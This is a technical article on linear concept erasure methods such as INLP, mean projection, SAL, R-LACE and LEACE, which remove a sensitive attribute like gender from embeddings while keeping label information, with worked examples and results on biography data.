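# Linear feature maps that remove a sensitive attribute while keeping label information

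## What a linear map can remove and what it can keep

Linear concept erasure methods multiply a feature vector x, which may describe a person, a text or an image, by a fixed matrix. This is meant to prevent linear models trained on the result from predicting a sensitive attribute z, such as gender. Usually there is also a label y that someone has good reason to predict, such as a person's profession, and the methods aim to let linear models still predict it well.

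The problem arises when someone wants to share features. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that runs chest X-rays through a large pretrained network, which turns each image into a vector of numbers called an embedding. An honest recipient wants to use the embeddings to train a model that detects a collapsed lung (y). An attacker, who may be the same recipient, knows for some patients whether they have a chest tube (z), a trace of past invasive treatment, and wants to infer it for the others. Hospitals may still want to share embeddings because they take less storage and bandwidth than images and spare the recipient most of the computing.

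Removing a sensitive attribute can be useful even when there is no attacker. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a model that screens CVs by profession, where the employer does not want gender to influence the result. Gender and profession are correlated in real data, so removing gender can damage the information about profession.

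### Why people edit the features, and why with a linear map

Deleting the z column is not enough to remove the attribute, because the other features contain "redundant encodings" of it, from which a model can work it out again (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how strong these encodings are by training classifiers to predict z from all the other features and scoring them by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with z = 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the other group, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

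The AUROC was 0.93 for gender in Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, and 0.998 for gender in a collection of chest X-rays. It was only 0.69 for race in Compas, a dataset on reoffending by criminal defendants, so the strength of the proxies varies a lot between datasets.

Results in public policy trials were equally uneven. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) covers four settings in which researchers left the attribute out. Fairness improved somewhat for school crowdfunding and student outcomes, but disparities remained in both. Fairness did not change for housing safety, and the models for inmate mental health became slightly less fair. This remedy is not available for embeddings, because they have no gender column to delete.

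So people change the features themselves. This is attractive because, as De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues (2025) write in *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning*, a model's predictions cannot contain more information about z than its inputs do. Whoever removes z from the inputs therefore doesn't need to supervise the models that others later train on them.

Ideally, no function could recover z from the cleaned features. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, point out that a linear projection may not be flexible enough to achieve this. They therefore require only that every linear function of the new features be uncorrelated with z. Most of the methods here relax the goal in the same way, so nonlinear models may still recover z.

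A linear map takes little computation to fit, because a formula gives it directly from a few averages over the data, with no training loop. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the embeddings of BERT, a language model, about a hundred times faster than a method that searches for its map by gradient steps. The averages can be updated as the data stream in, without storing all the embeddings, and the network that produced the embeddings stays unchanged. Fitting the map requires knowing the sensitive attribute z for each example used, but the map can then be applied to new examples whose z is unknown.

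Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used a linear map to remove the language or the source of a document from text embeddings. In one multilingual search task, the share of queries whose top result was the right document rose from 0.18 to 0.83, and performance on unrelated benchmarks did not fall. Language is easy to remove in such a search because it has little to do with what the searcher wants to find, while gender and profession are harder to separate.

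### A two-feature example

The following example is small enough to work out by hand. Each person has two features, x1 and x2, both with mean zero. Let y = 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, and z = 1 for men and 0 for women. Half of the people are surgeons and half are men. Men make up 70% of the surgeons and 30% of the nurses. (The numbers are invented.)

| Feature | Variance | Covariance with z | Covariance with y |
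|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The matrix Σxx has the features' variances on its diagonal and their covariances with each other off the diagonal. Here x1 and x2 are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1, so Σxx = diag(4, 1). If we plot each person as a point, the points form an ellipse twice as long in the x1 direction as in the x2 direction.

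The cross-covariance Σxz = (0.4, 0.2) lists the covariances of each feature with the attribute, and Σxy = (0.4, −0.1) lists those with the label. For a binary attribute, Σxz is the average man's features minus the average woman's, multiplied by the share of men times the share of women, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So the average man is 1.6 higher than the average woman on x1 and 0.8 higher on x2. Likewise, the average surgeon is 1.6 higher than the average nurse on x1 and 0.4 lower on x2.

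Both y and z have variance 0.25. Their covariance is 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1.

R², the usual measure of how well a linear model can do before anything is removed, is the share of a variable's variance that the best linear predictor explains. It is 0 when the best predictor is a constant and 1 when that predictor fits every point exactly.

Whitening makes R² easy to compute. It is a linear change of coordinates that turns the elliptical cloud into a round one, so that every feature has variance one and no two are correlated. In the example it only means dividing x1 by 2, its standard deviation. The arrow Σxz becomes (0.2, 0.2) and the arrow Σxy becomes (0.2, −0.1). R² is then the squared length of the arrow divided by the variance of the thing to be predicted:

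- for z: (0.04 + 0.04) / 0.25 = 0.32
- for y: (0.04 + 0.01) / 0.25 = 0.20

In the original coordinates, the best predictors are 0.5 + 0.1·x1 + 0.2·x2 for gender (z) and 0.5 + 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2 for profession (y). A linear model predicts gender from these features better than it predicts profession, so they are a poor starting point for someone who wants to share only profession.

Deleting one feature does not help much. Deleting either x1 or x2 still leaves an R² of 0.16 for z, and deleting x1 also lowers the R² for y to 0.04. Removing z by deleting columns would require deleting both.

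### The condition PΣxz = 0

A linear map can remove a direction that runs diagonally across the features, which deleting columns cannot do. Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* exactly which maps work. A matrix P hides z from linear predictors if and only if

PΣxz = 0.

Here, a map "hides" z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of z from the new features has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Researchers call this linear guardedness. A loss is convex if the loss of the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses, as with squared error and logistic loss. The LEACE proof shows that guardedness requires the covariance of the new features with z, PΣxz, to be zero. For a binary z such as gender, this happens exactly when men and women have the same average new features.

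Most of the maps in use are projections, which means that applying one twice gives the same result as applying it once. A projection acts like sunlight casting shadows on a wall. Points that differ only along the direction of the rays cast the same shadow, so the map loses that direction. The lost direction is the kernel, the set of vectors that the map sends to zero. The wall is the range, the set of points that the map leaves where they are. The projection is orthogonal if the rays hit the wall at a right angle and oblique if they hit it at a slant.

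The condition PΣxz = 0 fixes the direction of the rays, since Σxz must lie in the kernel. It leaves the wall free.

In the example, every row (a, b) of P must satisfy 0.4a + 0.2b = 0, so b = −2a. Every row is therefore a multiple of (1, −2), and every new feature is a multiple of x1 − 2x2. The covariance of x1 − 2x2 with z is 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0. Its covariance with y is 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6, so a linear model can still learn something about profession from it.

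A person at (4, 1) has x1 − 2x2 = 2. The orthogonal projection moves this person to (0.4, −0.8), and an oblique projection onto the x1 axis moves them to (2, 0). Both points still have x1 − 2x2 = 2, so a newly fitted linear model can adjust its weights to make the same predictions from either projection.

Holstege and colleagues proved that any two projections with the same kernel give the same predictions after someone refits a linear model without regularization, that is, without a penalty on large weights. The kernel alone determines how much linear information about y is lost, and they give a formula for the amount lost with their method, SPLINCE. The projection's range, the subspace it maps onto, matters when the refitted model has such a penalty or when nobody refits the model.

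The loss looks worse in this example than it usually is because there are only two features, so removing one direction removes half of the space. An embedding may have hundreds of dimensions, and removing a binary z still removes only one of them. The loss depends on how much of y lies along that direction.

### When the label and the attribute go together

Some of the conflict between hiding z and predicting y comes from the base rates, the share of each group with y = 1. This part doesn't depend on the map or the features. Among 1,000 people in the example, 350 of the 500 men and 150 of the 500 women are surgeons, so the base rates are 70% and 30%.

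Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of z. In this example, the model must predict "surgeon" for the same share of men as women. A perfect predictor of y violates this requirement because 70% of the men and 30% of the women are surgeons.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives a lower bound on a model's error when it predicts a label at the same rate in groups with different base rates. Suppose a model calls the same share r of each group surgeons, when the true shares are 0.7 for men and 0.3 for women. Its error rate is at least the distance between r and 0.7 among men, and at least the distance between r and 0.3 among women. The two error rates must add up to at least 0.4, the gap between the base rates. With groups of equal size, at least 20% of all predictions are wrong. A model can reach this limit by calling half of each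 group surgeons, which mislabels 100 male surgeons as nurses and 100 female nurses as surgeons. If one group is small, the overall error rate may look low even though most of the errors are in that group. In Adult, where 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, a model that predicts high income at the same rate for both groups must have an error rate of about 10% or more in at least one of them.

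Hardt and colleagues instead proposed equalized odds, which requires predictions to be independent of z among people with the same true label. For example, a model that separates surgeons from nurses must classify male and female surgeons as surgeons at the same rate, and must misclassify male and female nurses as surgeons at the same rate. A perfect predictor meets this requirement because it classifies every surgeon and no nurse as a surgeon, whatever their gender.

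Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that features satisfying both criteria carry no information about y when base rates differ. They start from the identity that the overall difference between the two groups equals a weighted average of their differences within each label, plus the base-rate gap times the difference that the label makes. If the groups do not differ overall or within either label, the last term must be zero, and since the base-rate gap is not zero, the label makes no difference.

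They also derived what partial removal can buy. For a yes-or-no decision, call the signal the share of surgeons whom the model calls surgeons minus the share of nurses whom it calls surgeons. Within each group, the signal is at most

(gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / base-rate gap,

where the error-rate gaps compare men and women with the same label. Suppose a model calls 80% of surgeons and 30% of nurses surgeons, in both sexes alike. Its signal is 0.5, so it must select men and women at rates at least 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 apart. It does exactly that, with 65% and 45%. Smola and Smola trained three established kinds of fair-feature encoder on Adult, Compas and Californian income data. All of them stayed under the limit, and most fell well short of it, so existing methods often give up more signal than the base rates force them to.

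Researchers disagree about which criterion should be relaxed. Hardt and colleagues argued that a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory when its predictions simply match the actual outcomes. They added that a model can meet demographic parity by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. This argument is strong if the labels are correct, but the labels may not be.

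Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by taking the women in Adult's training data who earn more than $50,000 and flipping 20% of their labels to "below". On unaltered test data, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners whom the model correctly identified grew from 0.08 to 0.21. When all of those labels were flipped, the gap reached 0.55. The same treatment had no significant effect for race in Compas, where the other features predict race less well and the model is less able to single out the people whose labels were changed. A predictor that reproduces biased labels perfectly still satisfies equalized odds as measured against those labels, so someone who distrusts the labels has a reason to want demographic parity and accept its drawbacks.

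Linear guardedness is weaker than demographic parity because it only guarantees that every linear score has the same average in both groups. This still rules out a linear score equal to y, because y and z have covariance 0.1. Even with ideal features, the best linear score for y that is uncorrelated with z is y − 0.4z, up to a constant, and its R² for y is 0.84.

This score is 1 for female surgeons, 0.6 for male surgeons, 0 for female nurses and −0.4 for male nurses. Its average is 0.3 for both men and women, so it satisfies linear guardedness. But a threshold of 0.5 selects every surgeon and no nurses. That is 70% of the men and 30% of the women, which violates demographic parity despite the equal averages.

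The same score shows why one overall test for z can mislead. Its AUROC for gender across all 1,000 people is 0.49, close to chance, but among surgeons every woman scores higher than every man, and the same is true among nurses. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, meaning what the features reveal about z beyond what the label reveals. They distinguish it from what can be guessed from the label alone. In the example, a person who knows only y can rank people by gender with an AUROC of 0.70, and no change to the features will prevent that.

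## Removing gender from biographies by projecting out a classifier or a mean difference

The example of surgeons and nurses resembles a real collection of biographies, on which all the methods in this section were tested by their inventors. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, took 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The first sentence of each biography names the person's profession, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They cut that sentence and trained classifiers to predict the profession from the rest, which might mention a degree, patient support and experience in weight loss surgery. The 28 professions (y) range in size from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. Gender (z) comes from the pronouns, so the dataset has only men and women.

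The measure of bias here is the true-positive-rate gap. For surgeons, this is the share of female surgeons that the classifier labels as surgeons, minus the same share for male surgeons. Equalized odds would require a gap of zero in every profession.

When a classifier recognises women less often than men, it can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose that 30 of 100 surgeons are women, and that a recruiter's classifier recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men. It finds 18 women and 56 men, so only 24% of the surgeons it finds are women. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this pattern across professions. The smaller the share of women in a profession, the worse the classifiers did on women relative to men, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86. Deleting first names and words such as "she" and "Mr" reduced the gaps and barely affected accuracy, but the correlations were still 0.71 to 0.74,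 evidently because other words in the biographies revealed gender.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed gender from the features instead of from the text. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from x. It gives each feature a weight. Call the vector of weights w.
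2. Remove from every x its component along w, by multiplying x by I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw). All the new points lie in the classifier's nullspace, the set of points where w·x = 0, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected features and remove its direction too. Continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common gender.

Each new w is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the rounds together amount to one orthogonal projection. Afterwards, the user refits a linear model for profession on the projected features.

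For the biographies, they also tried to limit conditional leakage by training each round's gender classifier only on people from one randomly chosen profession.

The bias score is the square root of the mean squared gap across professions. With BERT embeddings, 300 rounds of INLP lowered this score from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy on profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With FastText word vectors, 150 rounds lowered it from 0.184 to 0.089, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.0%. With simple word counts, 100 rounds lowered it from 0.203 to 0.124, and accuracy rose slightly. For FastText, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in a profession fell to 0.43, even though INLP left names and pronouns in the text. Deleting those words had lowered the correlation only to 0.71.

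INLP roughly halved the gap for embeddings but lowered accuracy by five or six percentage points. Later methods avoided most of that drop.

### Why one round is too few and many are too many

One round of INLP removes the direction w, but the condition PΣxz = 0 requires removing the direction Σxz, which is usually different. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) showed this for least squares, where the best weights are Σxx⁻¹Σxz. These weights always point along Σxz if the features are whitened, but not in general.

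In the running example, the best predictor of gender has weights 0.1 and 0.2, so w points along (1, 2), while Σxz points along (2, 1). The weight on x1 is smaller because x1 varies more, so a difference of one unit in x1 is weaker evidence of gender. Removing w leaves only multiples of 2x1 − x2, which still has a covariance of 0.6 with gender. The R² for gender falls from 0.32 to 0.08. A second round removes the only direction left, and therefore all information about profession.

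Other classifiers have the same problem. Most of the INLP experiments used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, pointed out that the outermost points of each group determine this boundary. Interior points hardly affect it, but they do affect the group means, on which guardedness depends.

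Ravfogel and colleagues found that after one round of INLP on BERT embeddings of the biographies, a new classifier still predicted gender with 99.0% accuracy, compared with 99.3% before. After 100 rounds its accuracy was 53.2%, no better than always guessing the more common gender, but accuracy on profession had fallen from 79.1% to 71.9%.

The later rounds delete directions that have little to do with gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues showed this with GloVe, another set of word vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, the similarities between these vectors had a correlation of 0.49 with human judgements of word similarity, up from 0.37. Most of this improvement came from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender. Deleting random directions alone raised the correlation to 0.45, and removing gender in one step and then deleting 34 random directions raised it to 0.48.

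### One projection along the difference in means

Mean projection trains no classifier. It subtracts the average features of one gender from those of the other and removes the resulting direction with an orthogonal projection P. The cross-covariance between features and gender, Σxz, is a constant multiple of the same difference, so a single projection gives PΣxz = 0.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also works for attributes with several values. SAL computes the singular value decomposition of the matrix of covariances between each feature and each component of z. The first direction this gives in feature space has the highest covariance with z, the second has the highest among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. SAL removes the first k directions.

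If z is binary and coded as one number, the matrix has a single column, Σxz. Its decomposition has only one direction with non-zero covariance, which is Σxz itself, scaled to length one. SAL and mean projection are then the same map:

P = I − ΣxzΣxzᵀ / (ΣxzᵀΣxz).

In the running example, ΣxzᵀΣxz = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, and the formula gives P = [[0.2, −0.4], [−0.4, 0.8]]. The covariance with gender becomes zero, and Σxy shrinks from (0.4, −0.1) to (0.12, −0.24). For someone who refits the profession model, the loss is smaller than this shrinkage suggests, with R² falling only from 0.20 to 0.18.

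| Map | R² for gender | R² for profession | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0 |
| INLP, one round | 0.08 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean projection or SAL | 0 | 0.18 | 3.4 |

The last column is the average squared distance between a person's old and new positions. For mean projection it is 3.4, out of a total variance of 5. It is so large because the removed direction, (2, 1), lies close to the x1 axis, along which people differ most.

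Shao and colleagues had to remove two directions from GloVe vectors to remove binary gender. After they removed one, a linear classifier still predicted gender perfectly, and after they removed two, its accuracy was 50.2%. This is probably because of how gender was coded. If one codes gender as two columns and doesn't first subtract the average features, the strongest direction mostly reflects what all the words have in common, and the second reflects the difference between the genders.

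On the biographies with BERT embeddings, removing two directions with SAL lowered the bias score from 0.21 to 0.09 and accuracy from 80% to 78%. INLP lowered the bias score further, to 0.06, but accuracy fell to 69%. SAL took 0.35 seconds to fit, compared with 35 minutes for INLP.

INLP and SAL differed most when the label and the attribute were strongly correlated. Shao and colleagues also classified tweets as positive or negative, with the author's dialect (African American or Standard American English) as the attribute. When 80% of the positive tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the negative tweets in the other, the original gap was 0.40. INLP reduced it to 0.01, but mostly by making the classifier much less accurate, with accuracy falling from 72% to 52%. SAL with two directions kept the accuracy at 72% and reduced the gap to 0.18.

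Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared mean projection with INLP. On GloVe vectors, one mean projection reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to do the same. Mean projection also disturbed the vectors less. Of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), mean projection changed 8 and INLP changed 43.

On the biographies the two methods came out about equal:

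| Features | Method | Accuracy on profession | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | INLP | 73.6% | 0.103 |
| FastText | Mean projection | 75.6% | 0.092 |
| BERT | INLP | 74.7% | 0.065 |
| BERT | Mean projection | 75.2% | 0.083 or 0.087 (the paper gives both) |

This test, however, removed 28 mean differences rather than one, with one for each profession, while INLP ran for 150 rounds on FastText and 300 on BERT. Removing these differences gives men and women the same average features within each profession. Their overall averages can still differ, because men and women are unevenly distributed across the professions.

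### R-LACE: finding the projection by adversarial training

Ravfogel and colleagues described erasure as a two-player game. One player chooses an orthogonal projection that removes k directions to make z as hard to predict as possible. The other chooses the best linear predictor of z from what is left. They solved the game exactly for least squares, where the optimal projection removes Σxz and is therefore the mean projection again.

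They found no such formula for logistic regression. Searching among projections is hard because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Their method, R-LACE, therefore allows P to be any weighted average of projections. It alternates between small steps that improve the predictor and small steps that change P to worsen the predictions.

Removing one direction from the BERT embeddings with R-LACE lowered gender accuracy to 52.5%, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP had lost seven points of profession accuracy to reach the same level of protection. But the condition PΣxz = 0 makes R-LACE's search for a direction unnecessary here, because only one orthogonal projection removes Σxz and nothing else. When R-LACE removes one direction (k = 1) and the attribute is binary, it can at best match projecting out the mean difference.

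Hiding gender from linear classifiers reduced the bias in predicting profession but did not remove it. R-LACE reduced the bias score only from 0.145 to 0.109, and 100 rounds of INLP reduced it to 0.099. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the link between hiding gender and reducing this bias is "not clear cut". One reason is that the bias score is based on the true-positive-rate gap between men and women within each profession, while removing Σxz equalises only their average representations across all professions.

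### A classifier trained for gender also picks up profession

INLP assumes that a classifier trained to predict gender, often called a probe, finds the features that encode gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, objected that the probe also uses features that encode the label when gender and the label are correlated.

They proved that this can happen even in ideal conditions. Suppose that one feature contains only profession and another only gender, and that the gender feature alone separates men from women perfectly. A support vector machine still makes the margin as wide as possible. If the men closest to the boundary are all surgeons and the women closest to it are all nurses, giving profession a little weight moves all of these people further from the boundary. Everyone else is far enough away that this small change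 doesn't reduce the margin. The probe with the widest margin therefore uses profession as well as gender.

Projecting out this tilted direction mixes the two features, so a profession classifier that previously ignored gender will depend on it if the classifier isn't refitted. Further rounds delete more directions and can eventually remove everything.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, so that the classifiers had no reason to use it. They then froze these classifiers and ran INLP on their features, which should ideally have changed nothing. In one task, the label was whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero. In two tasks with tweets,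 accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping the removal early was not a reliable remedy. In an artificial dataset where label and attribute agreed in 80% of cases, the classifier depended more on the attribute when its accuracy began to drop than it had before any removal.

Mean-based methods partly answer this objection. The mean difference depends on all the data, not just the points near a boundary, and one step is enough, so no further rounds can destroy label information. But the mean difference also reflects profession. If the two features in the running example were y and z, Σxz would be (0.1, 0.25), where the first entry is nonzero because more men than women are surgeons.

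Mean projection would leave only multiples of y − 0.4z, the best score for profession that linear guardedness allows. INLP with least squares would do much worse. Its first probe would find the gender feature exactly, and the first round would remove it. The remaining feature, profession, would still predict gender because 70% of surgeons are men, so a second round would remove that too, leaving nothing.

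Kumar and colleagues had a different goal from linear guardedness. They would want a method to delete the gender feature and leave the profession feature alone, even though profession predicts gender. Mean projection also fails by that standard. A frozen classifier that used only the first feature would receive 0.86y − 0.34z instead of y, so it would count being a man against a candidate. Guardedness makes more sense if the aim is to stop others from inferring gender, and Kumar and colleagues' standard makes more sense if the aim is only to stop a classifier from using it.

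They conjectured that every method based on probes would fail in similar ways. R-LACE also trains a probe, but it lost only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on the biographies, so probe-based methods don't always severely damage label information.

### The number of rounds depends on the coordinates

INLP needs so many rounds that Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" encode gender in word vectors. Other researchers have since counted rounds to estimate how many dimensions a video model uses for a physical quantity. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that such counts can change when the same features are written in different coordinates.

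In the running example, INLP with least squares takes two rounds in the original coordinates. After whitening, it takes only one, because Σxz and the best weights for gender are both (0.2, 0.2), even though the people and the information about them are the same. Mean projection does not have this problem. The mean difference changes along with the coordinates, so the projection's kernel stays the same.

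Their proof uses a signal S, independent noise N, and an attribute that depends only on whether S is positive. With the features S and N, one round removes the attribute and leaves the noise. Replacing the first feature with S + aN, for any nonzero a, loses no information, since subtracting a times the second feature recovers S. But the procedure then takes two rounds and deletes everything, even though removing one well-chosen direction would still be enough to remove the attribute.

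If a is close to zero, the first round leaves so little behind that a real experiment may not detect it. Jin and colleagues tested a version in which the attribute was an angle, with 4,000 examples and 20 runs for each setting. Every run stopped after one round when a was 0 or 0.25, but needed at least two rounds at each value they tried from 0.5 to 2.

They found the same dependence in the features that V-JEPA2, a real video model, computes from photographs. They tried to remove information about whether a hand is touching an object. Before erasure, a classifier could detect contact with an AUROC of 0.82. After ten rounds, a newly trained classifier still reached 0.67 in the original coordinates, and 0.78 on average when they had stretched and mixed the coordinates before erasing. The differences disappeared when they used the covariance of the features to define which directions are perpendicular,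 which is equivalent to whitening the features before projecting.

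## LEACE: removing an attribute with the smallest change to the features

Mean projection removes the gender information that linear models can use, but in the running example it changes people's features more than necessary. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear map that satisfies PΣxz = 0 with the smallest change to the features. Belrose and colleagues derived it from their theorem on linear guardedness.

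### Why equal means are enough

By this theorem, features linearly guard a binary attribute exactly when both groups have the same average features, so that Σxz is zero.

To see why equal means are enough, suppose any linear model gives each person a score for being a man. Replacing each person's score with the average for their group, men or women, cannot raise the expected loss if the loss is convex. Everyone in a group has the same correct answer, and the loss of an average score is never more than the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality). For example, if two men score 0.3 and 0.9 and the correct answer is 1, their squared errors are 0.49 and 0.01, which average 0.25. If both got the average score of 0.6, the squared error would be 0.16.

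Because the model is linear, a group's average score is the score of its average features. If men and women have the same average features, they have the same average score, so the replacement gives everyone the same score. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as the model.

Only this last step requires the model to be linear. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the proof to polynomial models. For a quadratic model, the groups must also have the same average squares and products of features.

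Conversely, if the means differ, a linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. Starting from that guess, both expected squared error and expected logistic loss fall fastest when the features are given small weights proportional to Σxz, and the slope is zero only if Σxz is zero. In the running example, the best constant guess for gender is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Adding 0.1 × (0.4·x1 + 0.2·x2) to this guess lowers the error to 0.217.

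So if logistic regression can't predict the attribute from the features, neither can a linear model trained with any other convex loss. *MidSteer* (2026) uses the theorem for a different purpose, constraining the same cross-covariance to steer generative models while disturbing them as little as possible.

### Convex loss is not accuracy

The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, because the share of wrong answers is not a convex function of the score. Suppose a single feature x is 0 for every woman. For men, it is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. Both groups have a mean of 0, so x is linearly guarded. But a classifier that predicts "man" when x is above 0.5 and "woman" otherwise is right about all the women and 90% of the men. If the groups are the same size, its accuracy is 95%. If the rare value were −99, with probability 0.01, the accuracy would be 99.5%.

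A convex loss penalises the few large mistakes heavily enough to cancel the gains, whereas accuracy counts every mistake equally. The linear score 0.5 + 0.4x gives most men 0.9, which is close to the correct answer of 1, but it gives the others −3.1. The average squared error among men is 1.69, compared with 0.25 for always guessing 0.5.

AUROC has the same problem, as He and colleagues point out. In this example, x has an AUROC of 0.9 for gender. They add that a logistic regression fitted to its optimum on guarded features gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. An auditor who trained a logistic regression on x would therefore conclude that x contains no information about gender, even though a threshold on x identifies 90% of the men.

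This can only happen if the two groups' distributions differ in shape. If the men's distribution is a shifted copy of the women's, making the means equal makes the distributions identical.

### Deriving the map

LEACE minimises the average squared distance between a person's old and new features, E‖Px − x‖², subject to PΣxz = 0. Each row of P produces one new feature, so we can find the rows one at a time. Among linear scores that have zero covariance with gender, the first new feature is the one closest to x1, the second is the one closest to x2, and so on.

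Whitening turns this into a geometry problem. The whitened features in the running example are u1 = x1/2 and u2 = x2. Because they are uncorrelated and have variance one, the average squared difference between two linear scores is the squared distance between their weight vectors.

In these coordinates, Σxz becomes (0.2, 0.2). A score has zero covariance with gender if its weights are perpendicular to this vector, so the allowed weights are the multiples of (1, −1).

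The feature x1 equals 2u1, so its weights are (2, 0). Dropping a perpendicular from (2, 0) onto the line of allowed weights gives (1, −1). The first new feature is therefore u1 − u2, or 0.5·x1 − x2 in the original coordinates. The weights of x2 are (0, 1), and the nearest allowed weights are (−0.5, 0.5), which give −0.25·x1 + 0.5·x2. Together,

P = [[0.5, −1], [−0.25, 0.5]].

The general formula has the same three steps, which are to whiten, project orthogonally and undo the whitening:

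P = W⁻¹ (I − vvᵀ / vᵀv) W, where W = Σxx^(−1/2) and v = WΣxz.

If the features don't have mean zero, LEACE subtracts the mean first and adds it back afterwards. If some features are exact linear combinations of others, Σxx has no inverse, so LEACE uses a pseudoinverse instead. For an attribute with several values, Σxz has several columns, and the middle step removes the directions of all of them.

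For a binary attribute, we can also write the map in terms of ẑ, the best linear prediction of z from x:

Px = x − Σxz · (ẑ − E[z]) / Var(ẑ),

for features with mean zero. LEACE moves each person along Σxz, by an amount that depends on the predicted gender. In the running example, ẑ is 0.5 + 0.1·x1 + 0.2·x2 and has variance 0.08. A person at (4, 1) has a ẑ of 1.1, which is 0.6 above average, and so moves by 0.6/0.08 = 7.5 times (0.4, 0.2). The new position is (1, −0.5).

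### Why the projection is oblique

LEACE has the same kernel as mean projection, the multiples of Σxz, but a different range. It leaves a person's features unchanged only if the predicted gender is exactly average, which here means that x is a multiple of (2, −1). One round of INLP with least squares has this same range. LEACE's kernel and range meet at an angle of about 53 degrees in the original coordinates and at a right angle after whitening.

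LEACE's slanted projection changes the features less because it removes less of x1, which varies more across people than x2. Mean projection removes 80% of x1 from the first feature, while LEACE removes only half and subtracts more of x2 instead. The mean squared change is 2.5 for LEACE and 3.4 for mean projection.

The same P is also the best choice under other measures of change. If a user considers a change in x2 ten times as harmful as a change in x1, P is still optimal, because we found each row separately and each new feature is already as close as possible to the old one. The argument also works for any linear score a·x, so a·Px is the closest linear score to a·x that has zero covariance with gender. Every quadratic norm is a weighted sum of squared changes in such scores, so P minimises all of these norms at once.

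As a result, a least-squares model trained before LEACE needs no refitting. The best predictor of profession on the original features has weights 0.1 and −0.1. Applied to the LEACE features, these weights give 0.075·(x1 − 2x2), plus the constant, which is exactly the predictor that refitting would produce. After mean projection they would give 0.06·(x1 − 2x2), which is slightly too weak. Refitting without regularization makes the two methods equal, both with an R² of 0.18 for profession.

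LEACE doesn't use the label y, whereas SPLINCE, Holstege and colleagues' method, preserves the features' covariance with y instead of minimising the change to the features. LEACE also fails Kumar and colleagues' standard, for the same reason that mean projection does.

### Biographies: the result depends on refitting

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of the biographies. Afterwards, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. The effects on predicting profession were:

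| | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on profession | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| True-positive-rate gap (root mean square) | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| Correlation of the gap with the share of women | 0.867 | 0.392 |

LEACE lowered accuracy by two percentage points and more than halved the gap. In its own earlier test on BERT embeddings, INLP lowered accuracy by between five and six points for a similar reduction in the gap.

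These figures are evidently for a classifier trained on the original embeddings, because Belrose and colleagues then refitted it. Accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, so about two thirds of the reduction in bias disappeared. This matters for anyone who wants to share features, because recipients will usually train their own models.

Guardedness does not prevent this, because it concerns overall averages rather than differences within each profession. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) showed that a linear classifier trained on guarded features can still leak the attribute through its predictions when the label has more than two values, such as the 28 professions. When the label is binary, the leakage has an upper limit.

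### Erasing at every layer of a language model

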